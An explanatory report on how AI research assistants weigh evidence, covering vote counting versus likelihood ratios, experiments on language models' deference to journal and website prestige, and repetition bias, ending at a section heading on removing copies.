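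Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds the reply persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for their belief in human-caused warming, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to trust. The reply is less convincing in a divided field, where many researchers adopt their supervisor's position before they can judge the alternatives. Agreement from someone who trained in one camp and moved to the other is better evidence.

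Coady makes a similar argument about rumours. People prefer not to repeat things they find implausible, so many people have screened a rumour by the time it has spread widely. Alexandra objects that people find a rumour plausible when it fits what they already believe. In medieval Europe, false stories that Jews murdered Christian children spread easily among people who already hated Jews. But workplace rumours tend to be accurate, because they matter to the people who hear them and someone in the building usually knows the facts. Repetition is better evidence when the people who repeat a claim can check it and would suffer if it were wrong.

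Coady ends with what economists call information cascades, in which even careful followers can produce a misleading majority. A cascade can arise when people announce their opinions in turn, each with private evidence that points the right way two times in three. If the first two agree, the third should join them even if the third person's own evidence points the other way, since two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The same is true for everyone after that, so the majority reflects only the first two people's evidence, however large it grows. One time in nine, the first two are both wrong and everyone else reasonably follows them.

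### Counting studies

Scientists face a similar problem when they combine many studies into one conclusion. The crudest method is vote counting, in which a reviewer sorts the studies by whether they found a statistically significant effect and sides with the larger group. This can give the wrong answer even when every study is independent and honestly conducted, because a study that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect a real one.

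Suppose an effect is real but each study has only a 30% chance of detecting it. About seven studies in ten will miss it, so a majority vote of the studies will usually go against the effect. Running more studies makes this worse. The chance that most of them detect the effect is about 5% with ten studies and under 2% with twenty.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of the same results leads to the opposite conclusion from counting votes. If there is no effect, a study that meets the usual standard has a 5% chance of reporting one. A positive result is therefore six times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't (30% against 5%), while a null result is 0.74 times as likely (70% against 95%). Three positive studies and seven null ones have a combined ratio of about 25 in favour of the effect.

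This assumes that the reviewer can see every study. If researchers publish all their positive results but only one in ten of their null results, the likelihood ratio of a published positive study falls from 6 to about 2.4. An assistant can't correct for both problems by always adjusting in the same direction, because low power hides real effects, while selective publication can make nonexistent effects look real, as it seems to have done for 5-HTTLPR.

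A better method is to average the estimates, weighting each by its precision. The usual weight is one divided by the estimate's variance, a measure of how much it would change by chance from sample to sample. Doubling the sample size roughly halves the variance, so a study of 62,138 people, the smallest sample in the 2019 tests of depression genes, gets about 180 times the weight of a study of 345. The small study's estimate then moves the average only slightly, whether or not its result was significant.

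Precision weighting only deals with chance errors. If every study uses the same poor questionnaire, adding participants won't remove the error the studies share. Barnett gives an example of sources that share errors without copying each other. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex from how it struts, and one person, Dawn, judges it from how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions call a chicken male and Dawn calls it female, an onlooker should consider the two equally likely, because the millions all rely on the same cue and their agreement counts as only one observation.

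Some AI search tools still count how many papers agree. Consensus, which searches academic papers and summarises them, answers certain questions with a coloured bar, called the Consensus Meter, that shows how many papers answer "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". In the McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, a reviewer who tested the tool in 2025 criticises the meter for ignoring the quality of each study. When the reviewer asked whether ivermectin, a drug for parasites, can treat cancer, the bar leaned heavily towards "yes", but according to the written summary beside it, there wasn't enough evidence in humans. The reviewer saw similarly skewed bars for whether skin quickly absorbs fentanyl and whether essential oils improve memory.

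These were a few queries by one person, mostly in a free mode that reads the abstracts of up to ten papers, so they don't establish how often the meter misleads. But in the ivermectin case, the same tool's text was right, apparently reflecting that the evidence didn't extend to human patients, and the tally left this out. The McGill Office for Science and Society also points out that critics of pseudoscience often write in blogs and magazines, which the tool doesn't search. Few papers refute ear acupuncture, so the tally counts almost none against it.

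### Papers that assume a claim

Many papers that seem to accept a claim have never tested it. Computer science has a recent and unusually clear example. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to a list of variables satisfies a set of conditions that each involve three variables. With n variables, there are 2^n possible assignments. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the hypothesis by publishing an algorithm faster than it allows, with a machine-checked proof.

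Until then, researchers had studied the hypothesis because it implied that many other problems were hard, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For example, if the hypothesis was true, no method for finding k people in a network who all know each other could do much better than checking every group of k. A proof that the hypothesis implies something is equally valid whether the hypothesis is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand such proofs would leave the odds unchanged. An assistant could easily have mistaken papers containing these proofs for support.

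In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote of a stronger version of the hypothesis and similar conjectures that "we can't be completely confident that these assumptions are true", though he thought nobody was likely to disprove them soon. Assistants that counted papers would have missed this caution, because a paper can prove what follows from an assumption without saying how likely the assumption is to be true.

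The main evidence for the hypothesis was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch reproduces notes he wrote two years earlier, in which he called this kind of failure "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". How strongly it supports the hypothesis again depends on whether the attempts were independent. Suppose a fast algorithm exists, and each of ten attempts has a 90% chance of missing it. If the attempts are independent, ten failures have a likelihood ratio of about 2.9 in favour of the hypothesis. If all ten teams use the same techniques, so that they all miss it whenever one does, the ratio is only about 1.1.

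Computational Complexity notes that the hypothesis's consequences may still be true even though the hypothesis has been refuted. Finding the k people may still be as hard as everyone thought, but the old theorem no longer gives a reason to think so. The new algorithm also can't yet solve 3-SAT faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version behind the refutation's main theorem tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

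## Which signs of authority sway a language model

To weigh sources by how likely they are to be right, an assistant has to estimate that likelihood. It rarely has a usable track record for a source, and usually has only the name of the journal or website, the authors' names and employers, and the text itself. A model may respond to any of these signs, whether or not they are good guides to competence.

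### What research on people measures

Psychologists tested such signs on people long before language models existed. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students short articles on disputed questions, such as whether antihistamines should need a prescription. Students read the same articles, but with different named sources. The antihistamine article was attributed either to the *New England Journal of Biology and Medicine*, which 95% of students rated as trustworthy, or to a popular picture magazine, which 6% did. When the named source was trusted, a net 23.0% of opinions moved towards the article's conclusion, compared with 6.6% when it was distrusted.

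The names did not affect how many facts the students learned. Four weeks later they did not affect opinions either, apparently because the students had stopped connecting the arguments with the people who made them.

This experiment measured belief and could not have measured accuracy, because Hovland and Weiss wrote two versions of each article, with much the same facts but opposite conclusions, and put each source's name on copies of both. Students who trusted the medical journal therefore changed their opinions in opposite directions depending on which version they read. In this tradition, source credibility means how believable a reader finds a source, whether or not the source deserves to be believed.

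Tseng and Fogg, in *Credibility and Computing Technology* (1999), divide credibility into four types according to where it comes from:

- Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions, for example that friends tell the truth and car salespeople may not.
- Reputed credibility comes from third parties, who award prizes and titles or link to a website.
- Surface credibility comes from a quick look at something, such as the layout of a web page.
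- Experienced credibility comes from dealing with a source over time, as when a runner finds that a heart-rate monitor is accurate.

Only experienced credibility depends directly on the source having been right. Journal names and university affiliations mostly give a paper reputed credibility. Tseng and Fogg also name two mistakes. The gullibility error is believing a source that isn't credible, and the incredulity error is rejecting one that is. An assistant can make both in the same report by trusting a weak paper in a famous journal and passing over a good one on a personal website.

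### How the text is written

Signs of rigour in a text had little influence on language models from 2023. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models of the Llama 2 generation one paragraph from each side, and recorded which side each model's answer took.

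Adding scientific references to a paragraph, or rewriting it in a neutral tone, generally made it no more convincing to language models and sometimes made it less so. Adding an opening sentence that named the question the text addressed made it substantially more convincing. That sentence contains no evidence, so responding to it is a mistake. Ignoring the references is easier to defend, because a language model had inserted them without changing the underlying research.

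Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication details and told the models to use only the text. Their results therefore don't show whether the models would have responded to a famous name. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), by contrast, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o evidence that contained the right answer to a science question and came from either a reputable authority or an anonymous post. The models stated higher confidence when the source was reputable, but their answers were not always more accurate.

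### The name on the paper

In a larger set of experiments, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a venue's name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* reports tests of twelve models from six developers: GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and ten small open models with between 1 and 15 billion parameters. The researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase the title and abstract of each of a set of recent preprints twice. They then labeled the two paraphrases with different journals or conferences and asked a model to choose between them. Since the content was the same and the researchers controlled for order, a model that kept choosing one venue must have been responding to its name.

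When asked directly which venues were better, the models expressed stronger preferences than their choices had shown, and for some models the two rankings had little in common. Asking an assistant which sources it trusts is therefore a poor way to learn which ones it favors in practice.

The models' choices depended heavily on the subject. When they were recommending seminar readings, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) won 96% of its comparisons for papers on health and 19% for papers on computer vision. This is reassuring, because a model that followed only fame would have favoured NEJM for both. But PNAS, a prestigious general science journal, ranked highly whatever the subject, and *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a specialist machine translation conference for papers on computational linguistics.

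The NEJM result is also an easy test to pass because the journal's name contains the word "medicine". It doesn't show that the models know which of two medical journals publishes more reliable work, and that is closer to what an assistant needs to know when both sides of a dispute publish in medical journals.

Khan and colleagues next replaced the names with credentials, which the models used inconsistently. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour news outlets with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but it gave more weight to higher follower counts in its actual choices. Models also reacted differently to an outlet's age in years and its founding year, although both give the same information. They were more consistent with the h5-index, a citation measure for journals and conferences. A venue has an h5-index of 100 if 100 of its papers from the past five years have at least 100 citations each,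 and no larger number meets the same condition. All the models preferred higher scores, both when asked directly and in their actual choices, though the index has the same weakness as any other citation count.

These preferences reflect more than how often a name appears. The researchers searched ten collections of training text for news outlets mentioned together with the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News ranked low despite having more such mentions than CNN and the BBC, which ranked high. The search covered only one phrase, but the result suggests that models learn something about what people think of a source as well as how much they write about it.

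Newer models respond to names too. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports an audit of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing only the signs of authority attached to papers changed 39.2% of the recommendations, generally in favour of greater prestige. The commercial models were less susceptible than the open ones, which had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models saw titles and abstracts, so the effect might be smaller for an agent that reads whole papers.

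In the same audit, the prestige of the journal or conference mattered more than that of the authors' institution. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same order in four models, with a journal effect 5.7 times as large as the institution effect. If a model has to rely on one of them, the journal is probably the better choice, because its reviewers have read the paper.

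### When a preferred source beats a better result

If two papers are identical, choosing the one with the famous name does the reader no harm. To find out how much source preferences harm users in practice, Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had twelve models search the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. The models included GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A separate language model, which could not see web addresses or source names, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position.

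All twelve models favoured some websites and avoided others, and they largely agreed on which. In the scholarly searches, every model chose results from the most common website 16 to 34 percentage points more often than results from an average website. Every model also chose results from another common website 5 to 26 points less often than average.

The researchers also looked at pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other. They counted the cases where a model chose only one of the two:

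| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | How often the model chose the worse result (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

The names don't explain this whole gap. Much of the preference remained when the researchers hid the names and addresses, and the preferred websites may have had better results in ways that a list of requirements misses. To measure the effect of the names more directly, the researchers swapped the labels on pairs of results that met the same requirements. In scholarly searches, models chose the same result 9 to 21 percentage points more often when it carried a preferred website's label. The difference was 14 points for both GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In shopping searches, it reached 65 points for one model, so models seem to rely on the label less when choosing papers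 than when choosing products.

A website is also a less precise sign of authority than a journal. Many sites host papers by all kinds of researchers, and the choice of site doesn't affect a paper's quality.

Song and colleagues show how such a preference could arise. They invented pairs of online shops and trained three small open models to choose the product that better met a request. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose it 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good. When each shop had the better product in half the examples, the models showed no preference.

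Relying on a shop's name, as these models learned to do, is reasonable when the shop usually has better products and the buyer can't inspect them, but it is a mistake once the relevant facts are visible. A model could learn the same shortcut about journals if the answers its trainers approved mostly cited prestigious ones, though this experiment tested only shops.

### Telling a model to ignore the source

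Telling a model to disregard names does little to stop them from influencing it. Khan and colleagues gave models left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on each of 3,855 news events and asked them to choose one. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed the choices. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

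*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, an audit, found that mild instructions not to rely on authority made commercial models from more than one company rely on it more. Instructions also reduced how often the models mentioned authority faster than they reduced its effect on their choices. So when an assistant says it judged a paper on its merits, that is weak evidence that it did.

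Models can choose better when told what to look for. In another of Khan's experiments, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. But Song and colleagues found that telling shopping agents that a web address has no relation to price had almost no effect. Listing the same price for both products reduced the preference for the favoured shop by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model.

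The equivalent for a scientific literature would be to tell the model each study's sample size, whether it was preregistered and whether anyone has repeated it, and instruct the model to compare studies on those points. This seems more promising than a general warning about prestige, but none of these experiments tried it. Hiding the names would be simpler, but an assistant needs them to look up an author's record or notice that five papers came from one laboratory.

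### Choosing a source and believing it

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) found that models believe reliable sources hardly any more than unreliable ones, though a model that strongly prefers certain sources might be expected to believe them more. The researchers asked thirteen models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told the model that a particular news site had given a different number, usually a false one, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, as measured by a composite of published ratings.

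A model that used reliability well would change its answer more in response to reliable sites than unreliable ones. But the size of the change had a correlation of only 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Both are tiny on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true claims and away from false ones, but no better at taking the source into account. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, the best result of any model, but was still near chance at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones.

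These results are compatible with the strong preferences that Khan and Song found. Their models saw competing sources side by side, and in Khan's experiments the name was the only real difference between them. The models in this experiment saw one source at a time and already had an answer. A research agent does both kinds of task when it picks which search results to open and then draws a conclusion from them. Names could strongly affect which results it opens but barely affect what it concludes. That would be roughly the reverse of what it should do, because a first look takes little effort and can include obscure papers, while the conclusion should depend on who is likely to be right.

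Part of the problem is that models don't use the information they have about a source's reliability. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each site's reliability before answering again, the ratings were moderately accurate, correlating at 0.41 with the published scores. The changes in the models' answers then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but still only at 0.09 with the published scores. Asking for a rating first is easy and helps slightly. However, the experiment differs from judging scientific expertise. A general news site has no special competence on, say, the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984, so there is some reason to give its reliability little weight, but less reason to give more weight to its popularity.

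### Matching the speaker to the subject

People sometimes give scientists credit well outside science. Hoogeveen and colleagues showed 10,195 people in 24 countries obscure, meaningless statements, such as a call to "explore the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy", and attributed each one to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, sampled 301 of these people. On average, they rated the scientist's credibility 4.34 out of 7 and the spiritual leader's 3.69.

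Guan gave the same statements to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered once as itself and once in the role of the sampled people, which made twelve comparisons. The models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten, and the other two were ties. When Guan wrote equally empty statements in the vocabulary of physics, the models rated the scientist higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, mostly because the spiritual leader's ratings fell.

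So the models matched the speaker to the subject more closely than people did, much as Khan's models matched NEJM to medicine. This isn't necessarily an improvement on human deference to scientists, because nobody can be competent about a meaningless statement. The models were apparently responding to whether the vocabulary suited the speaker. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so other nonsense might produce a different pattern.

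Another of Guan's experiments is closer to Goldman's best evidence, the track record. Two people in a fictional village forecast the level of a river every week for twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times, and the model could see the full log. It then rated the probability of new claims that one or the other of them endorsed. The table shows how many percentage points more a claim gained from the better forecaster's endorsement than from the other's:

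| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause of another event | Spirit as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Someone relying only on the forecasters' records, taken at face value, would give a new river forecast a 90% chance of being right if it came from the better forecaster and 50% if it came from the other, a difference of 40 points. Qwen and Claude Sonnet came close to that difference, while GPT-5 and Llama showed half of it or less. All six models trusted the better forecaster more, which is encouraging for the idea of giving assistants track records.

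The results for natural causes, such as the claim that conditions in the goat pens caused a recurring fever, are more worrying. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 trusted the forecaster about as much on these causes as on the river. Good river forecasts may be a sign of general carefulness, but that justifies only a little extra trust. People who trusted Peter Duesberg about AIDS made a similar mistake, though his field was much closer to AIDS than river forecasting is to fever in goat pens.

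For claims about spirits, the models gave almost no extra weight to the better forecaster. Most of them considered such claims so improbable that an endorsement could make little difference. When Guan had the models answer as villagers who took spirits for granted, four of the five models that had shown a clear gap between natural and spiritual causes still showed it.

The forecaster's explanation of the method also mattered. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, the advantage on natural causes shrank by about 5 to 18 points. This is good judgement, because a method that doesn't explain past success gives less reason to expect success elsewhere.

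### Competence or prestige

Models are fairly good at telling which sources belong to a subject. There is much less evidence that they can tell which sources within a subject are competent, and in an unsettled field that is harder and more important. In the 5-HTTLPR dispute, both sides were psychiatrists, psychologists and geneticists writing in respectable journals. The 2003 paper appeared in *Science*, and the 2019 tests that contradicted it appeared in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*. Both journals suit the subject, so a model that used prestige to choose between them would lean towards the 2003 paper, which turned out to be wrong.

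Most of these experiments put different names on the same content, so neither version is more likely to be right and the results cannot separate competence from prestige. They show that names affect models' judgments, but not whether following names would make an assistant more or less accurate on average. In some fields, prestigious journals may well publish better work than obscure ones, and a modest preference for them would then help. Of the experiments with real sources, only the one by Ashkinaze and colleagues had an independent measure of reliability, and its models followed popularity slightly more than reliability. A direct test would be to take papers from one field whose findings have since held up or failed, swap the journal names, and check whether models could still pick out the sound ones.

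None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. The newest they covered were GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, both in the October study by Song and colleagues. Better models may still have the problem, since Khan and colleagues found stronger source preferences in larger models, and Song and colleagues found stronger ones in the newer Qwen and Llama models. But newer models are also getting better at judging claims directly, which would make them less dependent on the source's name.

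## How repetition overrides a source's standing

A model that favours one source over another may still choose the opposing claim if that claim appears more often. An assistant's search results often contain this kind of imbalance. One finding can turn up as a preprint, a journal article, a press release and a dozen news stories, while the paper that contradicts it turns up once. Repetition bias is a tendency to favour a claim because its text occurs more than once, even when no new source supports it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured it in *Whose Facts Win?* by first finding out which kinds of source models prefer and then trying to overturn those preferences by repeating the opposing claim.

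### Invented facts from invented sources

The researchers used 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, so that no model could know the answers from training. They made 7,440 pairs of tables that differ in only one detail. In one pair, Sarah Kim's date of birth is 15 October 1986 in the first table and 14 August 1987 in the second. The model reads both tables and has to choose one of the dates.

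The sources were fictional too. They were government offices such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, newspapers, private individuals, and social media accounts with names like @AthleticRecess3286. They were invented so that the results would reflect how models respond to a type of source, not to the politics or fame of a real one.

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 models with downloadable weights, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair they compared the model's answers with and without the source names:

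source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the first table's answer. Suppose a model gives the first date listed for Sarah Kim a probability of 0.60 when neither table has a source, perhaps because it tends to choose whatever comes first. If naming the civil registry above the first table and a social media account above the second raises this to 0.72, the preference for the registry is 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. The subtraction removes the part of the answer unrelated to sources. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

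Models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both types of institution above both types of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The preference for larger circulations disappeared when the researchers presented the same figures as article ID numbers, so the models weren't just responding to big numbers.

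### Two witnesses, or one witness twice

The researchers then set a government source against social media, the most and least preferred types overall, and gave social media an advantage in three ways. The table below shows the average shift in the models' source preference, in percentage points. A model that went from favouring the government by 10 points to favouring social media by 20 would have shifted by 30.

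| Support for the social media answer | Accounts | Copies of the table | Average shift | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two accounts named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 | Government |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 | Social media |

Showing one account's table twice should not have moved the models, because a copy adds no evidence. A second account might add some if its owner had checked the facts independently, but then it should count about equally whether its name is above a separate table or a shared one. In this experiment, the models instead responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources behind it. Repeating the table under the same account moved them by 30 points, while adding a second account's name above a single table moved them by only 6.

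Some of the gap between the first two rows might be justified, since two names above one table could mean that two people signed a single report, while two tables suggest two reports. But that can't explain the third row, where both copies carry the same account's name. Repeating a table with no source also reversed most of the models' preferences for named sources.

### The illusory truth effect

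People make a similar mistake. In 1977 the psychologist Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked participants to rate whether statements were true. Some were false, such as a claim that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Two and four weeks later, participants rated more statements, some of them repeats. *That’s just like, your opinion, man* recounts that participants judged the repeated statements more valid than the new ones, whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

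It is real but fairly small. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* pools 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it estimates that repetition raises ratings of truth by 0.37 standard deviations. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, found the effect immediately after the first exposure and also a day, a week and a month later. It even occurs with statements that contradict what people already know, according to Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*

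The usual explanation is fluency, meaning how easily the mind processes something. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, explain that familiar statements are easier to process, and that because ease and truth often go together in everyday life, people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. In their experiments, participants rated statements as truer the more often they had seen them, up to 27 times.

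The comparison with language models has limits. The people in these experiments usually saw a statement again after a delay and may have forgotten where they first saw it. Schuster's models received both copies together, with the same account named above each. Forgetting the source therefore can't explain their error, and there's no evidence yet that anything like fluency does.

### Beyond forced choices and small models

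Schuster's experiment was deliberately simple. Models had to choose between two answers about facts they couldn't check, without reasoning first. Most were much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The researchers repeated the basic comparison of source types with a third option, "Can't be answered", but didn't include repeated tables in that test. Eight of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 13%, even though they had no good way to decide.

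In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested four models on 1,635 disputed questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each model read up to ten documents that opposed its initial answer, either distinct real web pages or reworded versions of a single page. All four models changed their answers more often with the reworded versions, by 6 to 12 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model, changed its answer in 76.5% of cases with reworded versions and 67.6% with distinct pages.

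Part of this gap may instead arise because a language model wrote the rewordings. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured machine-written text. Asking models to reason step by step barely changed their answers, but Naphade did this only after the models had given a first answer, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason before answering.

The models changed their answers less often when they began with one document on each side. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, distinct pages also became more persuasive than rewordings, though this wasn't consistently true of smaller models. These results are encouraging for unsettled fields, where a competent search should find both sides. They also suggest that repetition is more likely to sway an assistant that searches for only one side.

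Another study, *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), tested whether models accept a single claim when there is no rival claim to choose. It showed four models news reports containing false claims about invented people and asked them whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three rewordings, three outlets |
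|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% |

Copies had a large effect on the two small models. Forced choice didn't cause the effect, because phi4 also moved from mostly answering "unsure" to almost always answering "true" when "unsure" was an option. But Llama 3.2 3B, which was also among Schuster's 13 models, ignored copies from a single outlet, although it had favoured a single account's repeated table when choosing between two answers. So the finding that repeated text matters more than the number of sources depends on the task, and for this model the number of named outlets can matter a great deal.

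Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest of the four models, and identical copies of a claim did not significantly affect it. But it accepted every false claim when three outlets reported it in different words. That is reasonable if the reports are independent, but rewording alone is weak evidence that they are. Scientific papers constantly repeat each other's findings, usually in new words, so a model that is not affected by identical copies could still count one finding many times.

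More copies don't always help a claim. Both small models accepted fewer false claims with ten identical reports than with three.

The newest models seem to distinguish new evidence from repetition better when the prompt makes the difference explicit. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote short fictional cases in which messengers pass on observations, and stated which original record each message came from. Adding a second, separate record changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 percentage points, while repeating the same message changed them by only 2.7. For Claude Opus 4.7 the figures were 27.0 and 17.3, so repetition had more than half the effect of new evidence. GPT-6 Sol's choices moved 42.3 points with new evidence and 23.0 points in the opposite direction with repetition, as if repeating a report counted against it. These cases identified the source of each message,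 whereas an assistant reading a real literature would first have to work out which papers share a source.

### Telling a model not to count copies

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model directly. Schuster and colleagues told their models to assess each source's credibility and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The instruction moved preferences back towards the government source, and it worked better against one account's repeated table than against two separate accounts. In most cases, though, it didn't restore the original ranking.

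Labelling repeated reports as copies can affect some models too much and others too little. When Metales and colleagues added a note that three identical reports all came from one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from accepting 76% of false claims to accepting none. It had accepted 64% of them from a single report without a note, so the note did more than make it count three reports as one. It also rejected true claims that carried the same note. The note had little effect on the two small models.

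Zhang and colleagues tried a longer rule that told models to consider each source's past accuracy and not to treat reports based on the same evidence as independent. In three Qwen models, the rule raised the effect of a second, separate record by 19 to 22 percentage points compared with the same case notes without the rule. It had no consistent effect on how the models responded to repeated messages, but repetition had little effect on these models even without the rule.

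A rule to count each source only once can make a model do worse, even if the model follows it perfectly. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt described how closely errors from the same source were related, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability exactly. They then told the models to follow the rule.

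This rule is right if the three reports from one source are copies, but it discards good evidence if their errors are independent. Starting from even odds, three agreeing reports with independent errors justify a probability of about 86%, while one report justifies 65%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases with independent errors, and the average squared error of their answers rose by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

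Five papers from one laboratory may describe the same experiment five times or five separate experiments on different samples. Counting the laboratory only once is sensible in the first case but discards evidence in the second, so an assistant has to read the methods sections to tell which case applies.

### Training a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues also trained the bias out of Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They kept a frozen copy of the original as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to give the same answers whether or not a table was repeated. Each training example had a plain version, U, and a version with one table repeated, R. The student learned by reducing this loss:

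L = λ · D(teacher on U ‖ student on U) + (1 − λ) · D(teacher on U ‖ student on R)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first part penalises the student for changing its answers to plain examples, which protects its existing source preferences. The second part penalises it for answering a repeated example differently from how the teacher answers the plain one. The researchers set λ to 0.2, so the second part counts four times as much as the first.

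Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 0.70 on a plain example. The student also gives it 0.70 there, but only 0.40 when the rival table appears twice. The first part of the loss is zero, D in the second part is about 0.18, and the total loss is about 0.15. If training raises the student's second probability to 0.65, the total loss falls below 0.01.

The researchers trained the student model on newspapers and individuals, then tested it on government and social media sources that weren't in its training data. They also gave it a prompt about credibility, so the results reflect the combined effect of the training and the prompt. When they compared the government source with repeated information that had no named source, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, a reduction of 79.2%, and the student kept 72.5% of its original preference for the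 government. When they compared the government source with social media accounts, the shift fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government grew from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

This is a strong result for such a small model, and it carried over to new types of source. But the student learned to answer as if nothing had been repeated, which is correct only when the repetition is a copy rather than independent confirmation. After training, the effect of two accounts with separate tables was closer to that of two accounts sharing one table, where the second account had never counted for much. This kind of training could therefore teach a model to ignore agreement altogether. It also preserves the model's original preferences, including any that don't correspond to a source's authority.

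Another approach is to reward a model for checking whether its sources are independent. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) sets out a grading rule for search agents that groups an answer's sources by where their evidence came from. An answer fails if all its sources lead back to one press release or original report. Two reporters who separately gathered facts about the same event count as independent. This is closer to what a scientific assistant needs, although the grader still has to trace the evidence correctly.

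### Removing the copies first

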